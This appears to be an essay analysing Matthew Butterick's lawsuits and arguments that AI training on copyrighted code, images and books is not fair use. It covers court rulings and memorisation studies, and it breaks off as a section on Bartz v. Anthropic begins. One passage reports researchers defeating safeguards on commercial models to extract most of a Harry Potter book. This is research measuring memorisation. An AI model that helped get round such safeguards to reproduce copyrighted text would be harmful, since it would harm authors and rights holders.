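# Matthew Butterick's argument that training AI on copyrighted work is not fair use

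## Fair use and Butterick's first objection to AI training, 2022

Matthew Butterick is a writer, typographer, programmer and California lawyer. Since 2022 he has argued that companies building generative AI copy creators' work to train their models without consent, credit or payment, and that fair use, the US rule that allows some unlicensed copying, does not excuse them. He began with software. *Maybe you don't mind if GitHub Copilot used your open-source code*, from October 2022, lists his credentials: two books on typography, a library of typefaces, and work with open-source software since 1998, including two years at the Linux company Red Hat. He had also contributed to the programming language Racket and released his own programs, including some AI software and Pollen, which he uses to publish his books online.

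### Copyright, fair use and open-source licences

US copyright protects original code as soon as a programmer writes and saves it. According to Rothchild and Rothchild in *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, the author then has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute copies, perform or display it publicly, and make derivative works from it. A derivative work recasts or adapts an earlier one, as a film adapts a novel, and normally needs permission from the earlier work's copyright owner.

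Fair use limits those rights. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the owner's market. Under the first factor, the court asks above all whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character and does not merely replace the original. Because the factors are vague and a court must balance them, lawyers often cannot predict the outcome of a case. Fair use is a defence, as Kühn (2022) stressed in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an open-source advocacy group. After the owner sues for infringement, the copier has to show that the factors favour the copying.

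An open-source licence depends on copyright. The author keeps the rights and gives the public permission to copy, change and pass on the code, subject to conditions. The short and permissive MIT License requires all copies or substantial portions of the software to include the copyright notice and the permission text. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is stricter. A programmer who puts GPL code into a project cannot release the whole under MIT terms, because they can pass on only the permissions they received. Someone who ignores a licence's conditions has no permission and needs another legal ground for copying, such as fair use. Where fair use applies, the copier needs no permission and can disregard the conditions.

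Copilot, the product that set off the dispute, suggests code to programmers as they type. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft bought in 2018, opened it to a limited group in June 2021 and began selling it to the public on 21 June 2022. Copilot ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code, including code on GitHub. As Rothchild and Rothchild describe training, the developers give the model a comment from the training data, such as a line of English explaining what a function does. They then adjust the model's numerical settings, by a method called stochastic gradient descent, so that its output moves closer to the code the comment described. After an enormous number of examples, the model can produce new code. Some memorisation is usually unavoidable, so the model sometimes reproduces training code word for word.

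Copyright is relevant to at least two steps of the process. Engineers have to copy the repositories to train on them, and the finished tool may give users code that someone else owns. In 2022 Butterick focused mostly on the tool's output. From January 2023 he also addressed at length whether the model itself is a copy or a derivative work.

### The June 2022 essay

In the week of Copilot's public release Butterick published *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, in which he agreed with those who considered the product "primarily an engine for violating open-source licenses". He had tried it on a small exercise. He typed the opening of a JavaScript function to calculate the nth prime number, and Copilot filled in the body. The code called a second function, isPrime, that did not exist, so he typed the opening of that one and Copilot completed it as well. He compared the result to the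 work of a talented 12-year-old who had met JavaScript the day before, and was not sure that it ran correctly. (It does, for any positive whole number, though slowly, because it tries every smaller number as a divisor.)

Butterick objected more to the uncertain licensing of Copilot's code than to its quality. If Copilot had learned those lines from open-source programs, they might be covered by the MIT licence, the GPL, no licence, or several licences that nobody can lawfully combine. Microsoft did not say which licence applied. It told users to take the same precautions as with any code they had not written, including "IP scanning", which Butterick took to mean checking for intellectual-property violations. But users can only check a licence if they know where the code came from, and Butterick wrote that Copilot "completely severs the connection" between the licensed code it learns from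 and the code it produces. Microsoft had thus made users wholly responsible for complying with licences without giving them the information they needed to do so. Butterick thought a tool that kept licence details attached to the code could in principle solve this problem.

The example illustrates the problem but does not prove a violation. Butterick did not trace either function to a source, and many programmers independently write nearly identical routines for testing primes. He conceded that using Copilot to finish single lines probably produced no violations worth worrying about, but argued that GitHub was not selling it that way, because all 14 examples on the product's page showed it generating blocks of code.

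In the essay, Butterick was more cautious about fair use than his later reputation would suggest. He called the question of whether training qualifies "far from settled" and was willing to suppose that it did, in which case the exception would override the licences. But even if the input qualified as fair use, he argued, the output might not. He predicted that Microsoft would never claim otherwise, since nobody can guarantee what a nondeterministic system will produce. He also did not want open-source authors to forbid AI training in their licences, because restrictions on use had never been part of the open-source ethos and a ban would also cover better-behaved systems that might come later.

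Butterick expected the market to deal with Copilot first. Organisations that own valuable software would forbid such tools as a matter of "basic legal hygiene", to avoid exposing their code to other people's claims. He was therefore not worried about the effect on open source.

### The October site

By October 2022, Butterick had reactivated his membership of the California bar and joined class-action lawyers at the Joseph Saveri Law Firm to investigate a possible lawsuit. On the investigation's website, he challenged the justification for training. He reasoned that anyone who uses open-source code must either comply with the licence or rely on an exception to it. Compliance would have required Microsoft and OpenAI to publish many attributions, and none were apparent. He concluded that they must be relying on fair use. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had indeed said in 2021 that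 training machine-learning systems "on public data is fair use".

Butterick replied that no legal authority supported this. Kühn had reported that the Conservancy asked Friedman and others at Microsoft and GitHub in June 2021 for references and received none. The nearest US case, *Authors Guild v. Google*, concerned scanning whole books so that people could search them and see snippets. Kühn thought that a search tool for code would be comparable but that a tool for writing code was not.

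The site is harsher than the essay and puts the burden on the companies, but its claim is still narrower than "training is not fair use". Butterick wrote that no US case had squarely resolved the question, that a court might well find some kinds of training fair and others not, and that nobody, including Microsoft and OpenAI, knew where Copilot stood. As in June, he distinguished training Copilot from using it. A ruling in favour of training would not protect Copilot's users, who were not training anything and might still have licence obligations for the code they accepted. He now had a better example than prime numbers, because Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, had shown Copilot producing large chunks of Davis's code, including when Davis asked for a sparse matrix transpose in his own style.

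On the site, Butterick also reversed his view of the harm. He now argued that if programmers could get open-source code through Copilot without any contact with the people who wrote it, projects would lose the users, testers and contributors they need to survive.

### What the complaint did and did not plead

In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*, Butterick (2022) announced a class action on 3 November 2022 and a second, similar one a week later. He wrote that the earlier suit was, to his knowledge, the first US class action to challenge "the training and output of AI systems". Both filings are joint work, and the second, *J. Doe 3 and J. Doe 4 v. GitHub, Inc* (2022), lists him as counsel with five lawyers from the Saveri firm.

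The lawyers built the case on attribution. GitHub offers thirteen licences to anyone creating a repository. Two of them give up the author's rights. The other eleven, including MIT, Apache and several versions of the GPL, require credit to the owner, a copyright notice and the text of the licence. The plaintiffs had published code under some of these eleven, and their lawyers alleged that Copilot gave users such code without the credit, notice or licence text.

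The lawyers again used small functions as evidence, but this time they identified sources. Asked to complete a function that tests whether a number is even, Codex added three test lines, the last of which gave "??" as the expected answer. The same lines appear in an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where the question marks are a blank for the reader to fill in. This is good evidence that the lines came from the book, since a programmer working independently would have no reason to write "??" there. The lawyers also matched a Copilot function for testing primes, line for line, with one in another textbook. That match is weaker evidence, for the same reason as Butterick's own example.

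The leading count of the twelve rests on Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering copyright management information (the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms attached to a work). Others allege breach of the licences as contracts, breach of GitHub's own policies, fraud, unfair competition and violations of privacy law. The lawyers deliberately did not allege ordinary copyright infringement. They wrote that fair use is a defence only to infringement under Section 501 of the Copyright Act, and therefore "cannot be used to avoid liability here". HackerNoon's *Copilot Was Launched Despite Its Propensity for Producing Unlawful Outputs* reproduces the same passage from the first complaint.

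Section 1202 carries statutory damages of at least $2,500 per violation. Nobody had measured how often Copilot produced unlawful output, but the lawyers assumed that each of its 1.2 million users had received one such output. They counted three violations per output, one for each missing item, which comes to $9 billion.

Butterick's site challenged GitHub to defend its claim about fair use, and 17 days later his side filed a suit designed to win without a ruling on that claim. The complaint calls training on public code illegal under federal law, but a court could decide every count without addressing Friedman's claim. Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, explains that the licences generally do not restrict how people use the code, so the plaintiffs could not claim that using it as training data infringed copyright. Owners of work under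 proprietary licences might be able to. This explanation for the suit's design is plausible, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did not accept its premise throughout. In the Section 1202 count, they alleged that the defendants had no licence to train an AI on the code, while in the contract count they relied on a licence to copy it and make derivative works.

The plan also probably didn't keep fair use out entirely. The plaintiffs had to connect the missing notices with infringement, and they alleged that removing the notices would induce, enable or conceal it. If the copying that followed was fair use, there would be less infringement to conceal, or none. The contract claim has a similar difficulty, because a defendant who never needed the licence can deny accepting it. The lawyers answered that the companies accepted the terms by using the code. In any event, the judge dismissed most of the claims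 in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

### Early replies

Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, answered the October site on his blog, TechnoLlama. He summarised Butterick as holding that no fair-use defence exists for training data, which is more than Butterick had said. But Guadamuz first questioned whether training triggered the licences' conditions, which apply when someone copies the code or makes a derivative of it. Whether a model does either when it reads code to learn from it would depend on the inner workings of Codex. Guadamuz, who noted that he was not a US lawyer, thought a derivative work unlikely. If there was one, he saw a good argument for fair use in *Authors Guild v. Google* and in *Google v. Oracle*, where the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse parts of Oracle's Java software, though he thought a court could go either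 way.

He was also sceptical about the outputs. Copilot had not reproduced Davis's code exactly, and Davis himself thought the code might have come from a third party's uncredited upload. That possibility is a problem for a claim about removing notices, because GitHub and OpenAI could not have removed a notice that was already missing.

Weinberg (2022), a lawyer who works with open source, questioned the description of Copilot as an "alternative interface" to open-source code. To him it looked more like a faster way to search Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Most of its suggestions seemed to draw on many repositories at once, and the snippets people already copied from the web rarely came with proper licences either. He also doubted the harm to communities, because most people who use open-source software never deal with its authors. He objected that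 GitHub's silence was not evidence of how strong its legal case was, because a company expecting a lawsuit has good reason to save its arguments for court. He is right about that. The lack of precedent left the question open for both sides, and Butterick comes close to admitting this in the next sentence on his site.

The fullest case for GitHub came from an unlikely publisher, the Free Software Foundation, which created the GPL. Rothchild and Rothchild, a law professor and a doctoral student in computer science, wrote while Copilot was still in beta testing and concluded that it likely did not infringe. GitHub's terms of service might already permit the copying, they argued, though a court could find the wording ambiguous. If not, they expected fair use to cover it:

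- **Purpose.** A developer writes code to sort a list, say, and GitHub uses it to teach a model to write code. They found this strongly transformative, and compared it to a service that copied student essays in order to detect plagiarism.
- **Nature of the work.** Courts had excused copying of software that helped others to write new programs.
- **Amount.** GitHub presumably copied whole repositories, but training needs very large amounts of code. Verbatim output was rare, at about 0.1% of suggestions by GitHub's figure.
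- **Market.** Copilot does a different job from the code it learned from, and no market for licensing training code existed.

The first point is the most open to attack. Unlike a plagiarism detector, which does not write essays, Copilot writes code that sorts lists, and a user may take that code instead of the original. Kühn's distinction between searching and authoring supports the same objection. The third point cites a figure of 0.1%, but by October 2022 GitHub was saying that about 1% of suggestions might contain a match longer than roughly 150 characters. The Rothchilds had themselves warned that near-verbatim copying, which the 0.1% left out, would weaken the argument. They also declined to consider whether Copilot broke free-software licences in ways that did not infringe copyright. Butterick and his colleagues sued on that ground, so the paper's argument would not have settled the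 case even if it was right.

### The ban that did not come

Butterick has kept adding dated notes to the June 2022 essay. One from early 2026 cites an economic study, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, which found that AI coding tools raise productivity but weaken the contact with users from which many maintainers earn their returns. This fits the fear he expressed in October 2022. He had also predicted that fastidious organisations would forbid AI coding tools for fear of contaminating their software, but in a note from about February 2026 he acknowledged that they had not. They evidently decided to accept the risk, but that does not settle the legal question. Butterick wrote that the question still lingers, and quoted the programming-language engineer Chris Lattner, who had examined a C compiler written by an AI. Lattner concluded that the AI had in effect translated large parts of two existing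 compilers, and asked where the boundary lies between learning and copying.

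## The claim that a model contains and derives from its training works, from January 2023

On 13 January 2023, Butterick and the Saveri firm sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on behalf of three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. The suit concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. Stability AI had released it in August 2022, after training it on about five billion captioned images from the web. The Copilot complaint had avoided claiming ordinary copyright infringement, but this one made it the lead claim.

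In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, a website published the same day, Butterick (2023) called the program "a 21st-century collage tool". In his view, the model holds compressed copies of the pictures it was trained on and makes new pictures by recombining them.

### From noise to collage

Butterick built the argument on three research advances. The first was diffusion, which a team at Stanford invented in 2015. The method adds visual noise to an image step by step until only noise is left. As Butterick describes it, the AI records how each step changes the image and can then reverse the steps to recover the image. He illustrates this with a diagram from the Stanford research, in which a blue spiral dissolves and is replaced by a red one that is slightly fuzzy in its lower half. He calls the red spiral a lossy copy, meaning one that has lost some detail, as JPEG images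 and MP3 songs have. He concludes that, in copyright terms, diffusion is "no different than an MP3 or JPEG".

In 2020, researchers at Berkeley improved the method and used it to blend two images. Laying one photograph of a face over another produces a double exposure, but adding noise to both, blending the noisy versions and then removing the noise produces one convincing face. Butterick called the noisy versions latent images and described them as compressed copies, though in the Berkeley work they were the same size as the originals. He argued that copyright law should treat both the double exposure and the blended face as derivative works made from two sources.

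Finally, in 2022, researchers in Munich ran diffusion on compressed images and found a way to steer the process with text. Butterick called the text prompt "a layer of magical misdirection" because it makes obvious copies of the training images harder for users to obtain. But he reasoned that all the visual information in the system comes from those images, so every picture it makes is derived from them, "regardless of outward appearance".

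This describes a trained model only loosely. Training adjusts one shared set of numbers until the model is good at estimating the noise in any image, and does not leave behind a separate recording of each one. A run that starts from random noise need not arrive at any particular training picture. The spiral diagram is misleading for a related reason. Its training data are points that together form a spiral, so the model recovered the shape of the whole data set, not an individual item in it. In the example of the two faces, the researchers supplied the photographs to be blended, whereas someone who types a prompt supplies none, and Stable Diffusion does not come with a library of latent images to draw on.

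The comparison with MP3 still has some force. An MP3 file is only a list of numbers, but it counts as a copy of the song because a machine can turn the numbers back into music. If a machine can likewise recover a particular picture from a model, it shouldn't matter that the model contains nothing that looks like a picture.

The complaint, which Butterick wrote with his co-counsel, goes further than the website and compares the model to a directory of billions of JPEG files. From this comparison the lawyers developed three legal claims: that Stable Diffusion stores copies of the training images, that the model is a derivative work, and that every image it produces is also a derivative work. Each claim needs different evidence, and the courts have treated them differently.

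### Every output as a derivative work

The claim about outputs was the broadest of the three and failed first. The lawyers alleged that every image from the system "is necessarily a derivative work", but they conceded in the same part of the complaint that an output is generally unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data", since it blends so many of them. They therefore needed a theory that did not depend on resemblance, and they found one in *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods*, a case about songs played at a bar. In that case, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners who have direct evidence of copying need not also prove similarity. The artists argued that they did not have to compare outputs with originals, because Stability had copied whole images to train on them.

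In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed this theory on 30 October 2023. He found it implausible that every training image was copyrighted, or that every output drew on a copyrighted one. Even if the artists narrowed the claim, he was "not convinced" that it could survive unless they alleged substantial similarity. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows these cases, described the order in *Judge Orrick rejects "21st century collage tool" theory* (2023) as a rejection of the whole idea. That is nearly right for the outputs, but Orrick did let the artists try again, partly because they had also alleged that some outputs were close enough to an artist's work to pass as fakes.

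Three weeks later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, reached the same result in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023). Butterick and the Saveri firm had brought that case for Richard Kadrey and other authors over LLaMA, Meta's language model. Chhabria explained that *Range Road* did not help the authors because they had not described any LLaMA output. In *Range Road*, the music companies had sent someone to the bar, who testified that the songs performed there were theirs. Even those companies would have had to prove similarity if the bar had shown that it played something noticeably different.

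The judges seem clearly right about this. The argument relies on two meanings of "derived". A picture can depend on millions of earlier pictures for its existence and still contain nothing that copyright protects in any of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that published a reply to the artists' suit, gives the example of a ten-line summary of a 15,000-line epic, which comes entirely from the epic but is not a derivative work. EFF also pointed out that a looser rule would apply to people, so an artist who borrowed the way a favourite colleague draws eyes could be sued even if the two drawings looked nothing alike.

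### The model as a derivative work

In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs also alleged that LLaMA was an infringing derivative work because it could not function without the expressive information extracted from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical" because he saw no way to regard a language model as a recasting of anyone's novel. The law professor Eric Goldman, who thought copyright law could wipe out generative AI, welcomed the order in his blog post *Facebook's LLaMa Defeats Copyright Claims* (2023). He was glad that the judge had quickly rejected what he called the owners' "overclaims".

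EFF had three reasons for thinking that an image model is probably not a derivative work of everything in its training data:

- A derivative work must be substantially similar to the original before it infringes.
- Much of the information in the model concerns things nobody owns, such as the fact that cats have four legs or the convention of drawing wavy lines to show shaking.
- The amount taken from any one image may be too small for the law to notice.

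The last of these is persuasive for a typical image but does not apply to an unusual one from which the model has kept a great deal. Chhabria's order has a similar gap. He rejected the theory the authors had pleaded, which was about what the model depends on, and did not consider a model from which somebody could recover a book. Orrick had dismissed the equivalent theory about Stable Diffusion because the artists based it on the compressed copies and had not yet explained what those were. Under his approach, the second claim largely depends on the first.

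### Four gigabytes for five billion images

EFF responds to the storage claim by pointing out that the Stable Diffusion model is too small to hold copies of all its training images, however they are compressed. The model takes up about four gigabytes, and its developers trained it on more than five billion images. That is about 0.8 bytes per image, while even a tiny image file has thousands of bytes.

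The artists' lawyers could cite Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, who had said that the company and its partners compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. That would be a compression ratio of 50,000 to one. The statement is awkward for Stability as a defendant, but EFF's arithmetic still rules out reading it literally.

The calculation disproves the claim that the model stores every picture, but the model could still store some, because 0.8 bytes is an average and training does not divide a model's capacity evenly. If one hundredth of the file were used to reproduce 400 particular pictures at 100 kilobytes each, the average for the other five billion would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79 bytes. The model is most likely to store pictures that occur many times in the training data, since it trains on them more often. EFF set aside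 the question of whether the model stores a copy of any image and returned to it later in the same piece.

The early evidence on that question came from a 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tried to recover training images from diffusion models. According to EFF, the researchers found a small chance that a model retains enough to recreate something close to a training image if that image was duplicated many times. Even with a prompt designed for the purpose, the chance was below one in a million. EFF concluded that at most a handful of copyright owners might have a claim, but that doesn't quite follow. If the figure is a share of the five billion training images, it could mean up to 5,000 images. That is still far fewer than the "millions—and possibly billions" of stored copies that Butterick claims on his site.

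### Measurements of memorised books

Researchers later made better measurements using books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose developers had released the weights, or numerical settings. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Half were a random sample, and the researchers chose the rest, including popular and obscure titles and books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs.

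Earlier studies had mostly reported the average share of training data that models memorise. A copyright claim concerns a specific work, so Cooper and colleagues went through each book from beginning to end. They estimated how likely a model was to reproduce each passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly, and counted the passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand. They could set the threshold this low because a model would almost never produce 50 correct tokens in a row by chance. To check, they ran the test on books published after Meta had trained its Llama models, and on a model whose developers had not used whole copyrighted books. The only passages that met the threshold were boilerplate, such as copyright notices, and famous quotations that appear all over the web.

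Most models had not memorised most of the books, but there were extreme exceptions. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. The researchers also got it to generate nearly the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows the share of two books that the models would reproduce, passage by passage, with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Kadrey.

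| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Chhabria was considering Llama 1 in 2023. A model that retains a quarter of *Harry Potter* is hard to describe as in no sense a version of any book, so J. K. Rowling might have had a better argument than the one he dismissed. Kadrey would not have had one, at least for *Sandman Slim*. Chhabria's conclusion about the plaintiffs' own books holds up fairly well. He ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025.

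Companies that sell access to a model can add safeguards against verbatim copying. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. In the best run for each system, they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to defeat safeguards to get anything from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from the other two. The settings differed between systems, so these results are not a ranking. The *Harry Potter* results are also not typical. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less, although Claude produced almost all of two of them.

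A company that uses safeguards to keep a memorised book from reaching users has a better defence against a claim about outputs. But the book is still in the weights, and Cooper and colleagues explain that this may legally count as a copy even when nobody has a practical way to extract it. They add that a court could order the destruction of an infringing model, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. A developer that releases its weights also faces more legal risk, since it gives the stored copy to everyone who downloads the model.

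Some models record more than general patterns from some books, but models do not store everything they are trained on. The book studies provide little evidence about Stable Diffusion, because they measured language models and because the books that models memorise most tend to be famous ones whose text appears in many places online. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' pictures.

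### The storage claim in court

In October 2023, Orrick found the storage claim unclear. The artists had alleged that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies, but had also described a process that used mathematics to capture something about the images. He told them to define "compressed copies" and explain how the program could reconstruct an image. He let them proceed with the simpler claim that Stability had copied images to train on them.

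The artists filed a longer complaint, with seven more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train and distribute the model. They cited Mostaque's statement, academic papers that reported near-copies of some training images, and outputs that imitated their work when someone used their names as prompts. This time Orrick was satisfied, and in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), his order of 12 August 2024, he wrote that two of the theories against Runway depended on whether the artists' works were "contained, in some manner" in Stable Diffusion. The first theory was that the trained model is an infringing copy or derivative work, and the second was that distributing the model distributes the works. He wrote that it did not matter at this stage if the model contained the works only as mathematical representations, and cited a copyright treatise on the point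 that a film is still a film on videotape or videodisc. In a footnote, he confirmed that the artists had now plausibly pleaded the compressed-copies theory that he had dismissed the year before.

This was a real but limited recovery for Butterick's side. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they state a plausible claim, so Orrick did not find that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's picture. He also left for later the dispute over whether any reproduction of training images was a glitch, as Stability said, or by design, as the artists said. The theory was now the more modest one that particular works are in the model in mathematical form. That is compatible with EFF's arithmetic, unlike the earlier idea of a directory of billions of JPEGs.

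Two European courts, ruling a week apart in November 2025, reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models store the works they were trained on. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich found that the models behind ChatGPT reproducibly contained song lyrics managed by GEMA, a German collecting society, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that both the storage and the output were unlawful. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, noted that the ruling covered only nine lyrics. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher regional court.

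The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported for *Press Gazette* that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim, holding in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", arguing that the term does not require an actual copy to have ever been made. The case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

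The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the courts applied different statutes to different kinds of model, and the Munich court had evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce specific lyrics. A court could accept both findings of fact, since one model may memorise a song while another retains no usable trace of a photograph. The London ruling is less welcome for Butterick because it concerns the same program as his case, though it does not bind a judge in California.

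Orrick will probably decide on evidence that neither European court had. On 28 September 2026 he set a new schedule for *Andersen*, with opening expert reports due on 8 December 2026 and a hearing on the motions for summary judgment on 29 September 2027. PayAuthors, in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), noted that this was the year's second extension and that no trial date is set.

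At the same hearing he will consider whether the artists can sue as a class. They propose to represent everyone in the United States who owns copyright in an image used to train the defendants' products. Cooper and colleagues warned that uneven memorisation complicates class actions over books, and it could do the same here. Even if Stable Diffusion contains some of the images, the court would need to know which ones, and most class members might have nothing stored in the model. The claim that Stability copied the images to train on them doesn't have this problem, because it applies equally to every training image.

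## The claim that copying for training is not fair use, from June 2023

A company must copy a book to train a model on it, even if the model retains none of the text. That initial copying became the main issue in the suits Butterick and Saveri brought for book authors. The two lawyers sued OpenAI in June 2023 on behalf of the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad. In July they sued OpenAI and Meta on behalf of Kadrey, the novelist Christopher Golden and the comedian Sarah Silverman, a high-school friend of Butterick's. The lawyers later sued the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Databricks.

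### The copies and where they came from

On the website for these cases, Saveri and Butterick describe training as copying at every stage. Developers copy text from many sources and feed it to the model, which adjusts its output to more closely resemble the copied sequences of words. They write that many of the books probably came from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies. They also cite researchers at MIT and Cornell who ranked books among the best training data for improving a model's performance. Either side can use that finding, because it suggests that books are worth paying for and that developers cannot easily do without them.

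The two lawyers also write that the model itself copies each work during training, which revives the disputed claim about storage. Their argument does not need this claim, because anyone who downloads a novel and puts it in a dataset has already made a complete copy. In the case before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books, but argued that the copying was fair use.

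The authors' other theories were failing by then. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* records that Meta had asked Chhabria to dismiss every claim except the one about training copies. Meta kept its fair-use defence for later. At a hearing in November 2023, Chhabria told Saveri that his head "explodes trying to understand" why every answer from LLaMA would infringe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, called the claim about training copies "the big kahuna".

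### Purpose, and the Google Books precedent

In a 2023 interview on the Lawyerist podcast, Butterick agreed that copyright should not make artists complete gatekeepers and that fair use exists to enable new uses. But he drew "one kind of red line" at making something that substitutes for the work copied. When people told him that *Authors Guild v. Google* had settled the matter, he replied that Google had copied books to build an index, which points to the underlying work. An image generator "doesn't point to anything" and just presents its picture. He made a similar argument about text to Bloomberg Law, saying that AI companies, unlike Google, were building machines that could compete directly with the writers they learned from.

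He also theorized that GitHub relied on fair use rather than its own terms of service because the companies wanted everyone's data, free and for ever, and fair use was "the magic ticket". That may well be true, but such a motive does little to show whether the four factors support fair use.

The main scholarly reply is the theory of non-expressive use, which the law professor Matthew Sag has developed. Copyright protects an author's expression, and copying normally matters because it brings that expression to an audience. Copying a text by machine to extract facts or patterns does not bring the expression to an audience, which would explain why courts excused both the plagiarism-checking service and Google's book scanning. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the court hearing the OpenAI cases, Sag (2026) argues that training is "profoundly transformative" and that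 judges should look at what a model produces "under realistic conditions". EFF had argued similarly in its reply to the artists, comparing the copying to a search engine's.

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, rejects the premise in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*. She argues that developers want books for their expression, meaning the way authors choose and arrange words, so it is wrong to treat training as collecting facts about the books. This seems right about why well-written books are useful, but it does not defeat Sag's argument by itself, because a model can learn from expression without reproducing any protected part of it for a reader. The dispute is about whether the court should judge the copying by the patterns extracted or by the product built from them.

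The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision to favour the product. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed a magazine to use a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol based on a photograph. The Court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, so new meaning or style was not enough to make it transformative. The Alliance argues that the ruling undermines the fair-use decisions the AI companies cite.

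Edward Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* offers another defense of the companies. It traces AI training to university research, and research is one of the purposes that the fair-use statute names. Lee also argues that the race with China for leadership in AI raises the stakes. The history is more helpful to a laboratory that trains a model to study it than to a company that sells access to one, since a commercial product does not keep a research purpose merely because academics invented the method.

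Companies also say that models learn from books as people do. Butterick answered that human learners do not need to copy millions of books. He complained that the companies say a model learns like a human until it does "something nasty", and then call it a black box. The difference in scale is real, but it matters less in law than the fact that a person who reads a borrowed or purchased book usually makes no copy.

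### Nature and amount

The second and third factors have mattered less than market harm. Novels and memoirs are highly expressive, so the second factor favours the authors. The companies copied entire books, as Google did, but that does not decide the third factor, because courts ask whether the copier took more than its purpose required. Copying whole books is reasonable if training is a legitimate purpose that needs them and excessive if it is not, so the third factor tends to follow the first.

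### Market harm and lost licence fees

Authors can try to show several kinds of market harm. The simplest is that readers get the text from the model instead of buying the book. Another is that the developer should have paid for a licence to train on the book but did not.

Counting that lost fee as harm is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if it needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, including those about parody and criticism.

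Copyright owners have a partial answer in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Scientists at Texaco had photocopied journal articles, and publishers had a workable system for selling permission to copy. The court counted the lost fees against Texaco, but only because the market was traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The Copyright Alliance says that robust markets for training licences now exist. Sag replies that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, that some deals only buy access or avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible.

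Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* argues that licensing is impractical because a system may need millions of works, and finding their owners would be daunting for the richest companies and impossible for smaller ones. Butterick's counterexample in 2023 was Shutterstock, a stock-image agency that he understood to have trained a generator only on its own licensed pictures. The example shows that licensing can work when one company controls a large catalogue, but clearing the rights to millions of books with separate owners is much harder.

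Existing licences weaken the claim that licensing is impossible, but they don't remove the circularity. The photocopying in *Texaco* was not transformative, so the case helps the authors most if a judge has already decided that training is not transformative either.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The first federal ruling on fair use for training a generative model came in a case that other lawyers brought against Anthropic. Judge William Alsup of the same California court considered several kinds of copying separately in his *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025.

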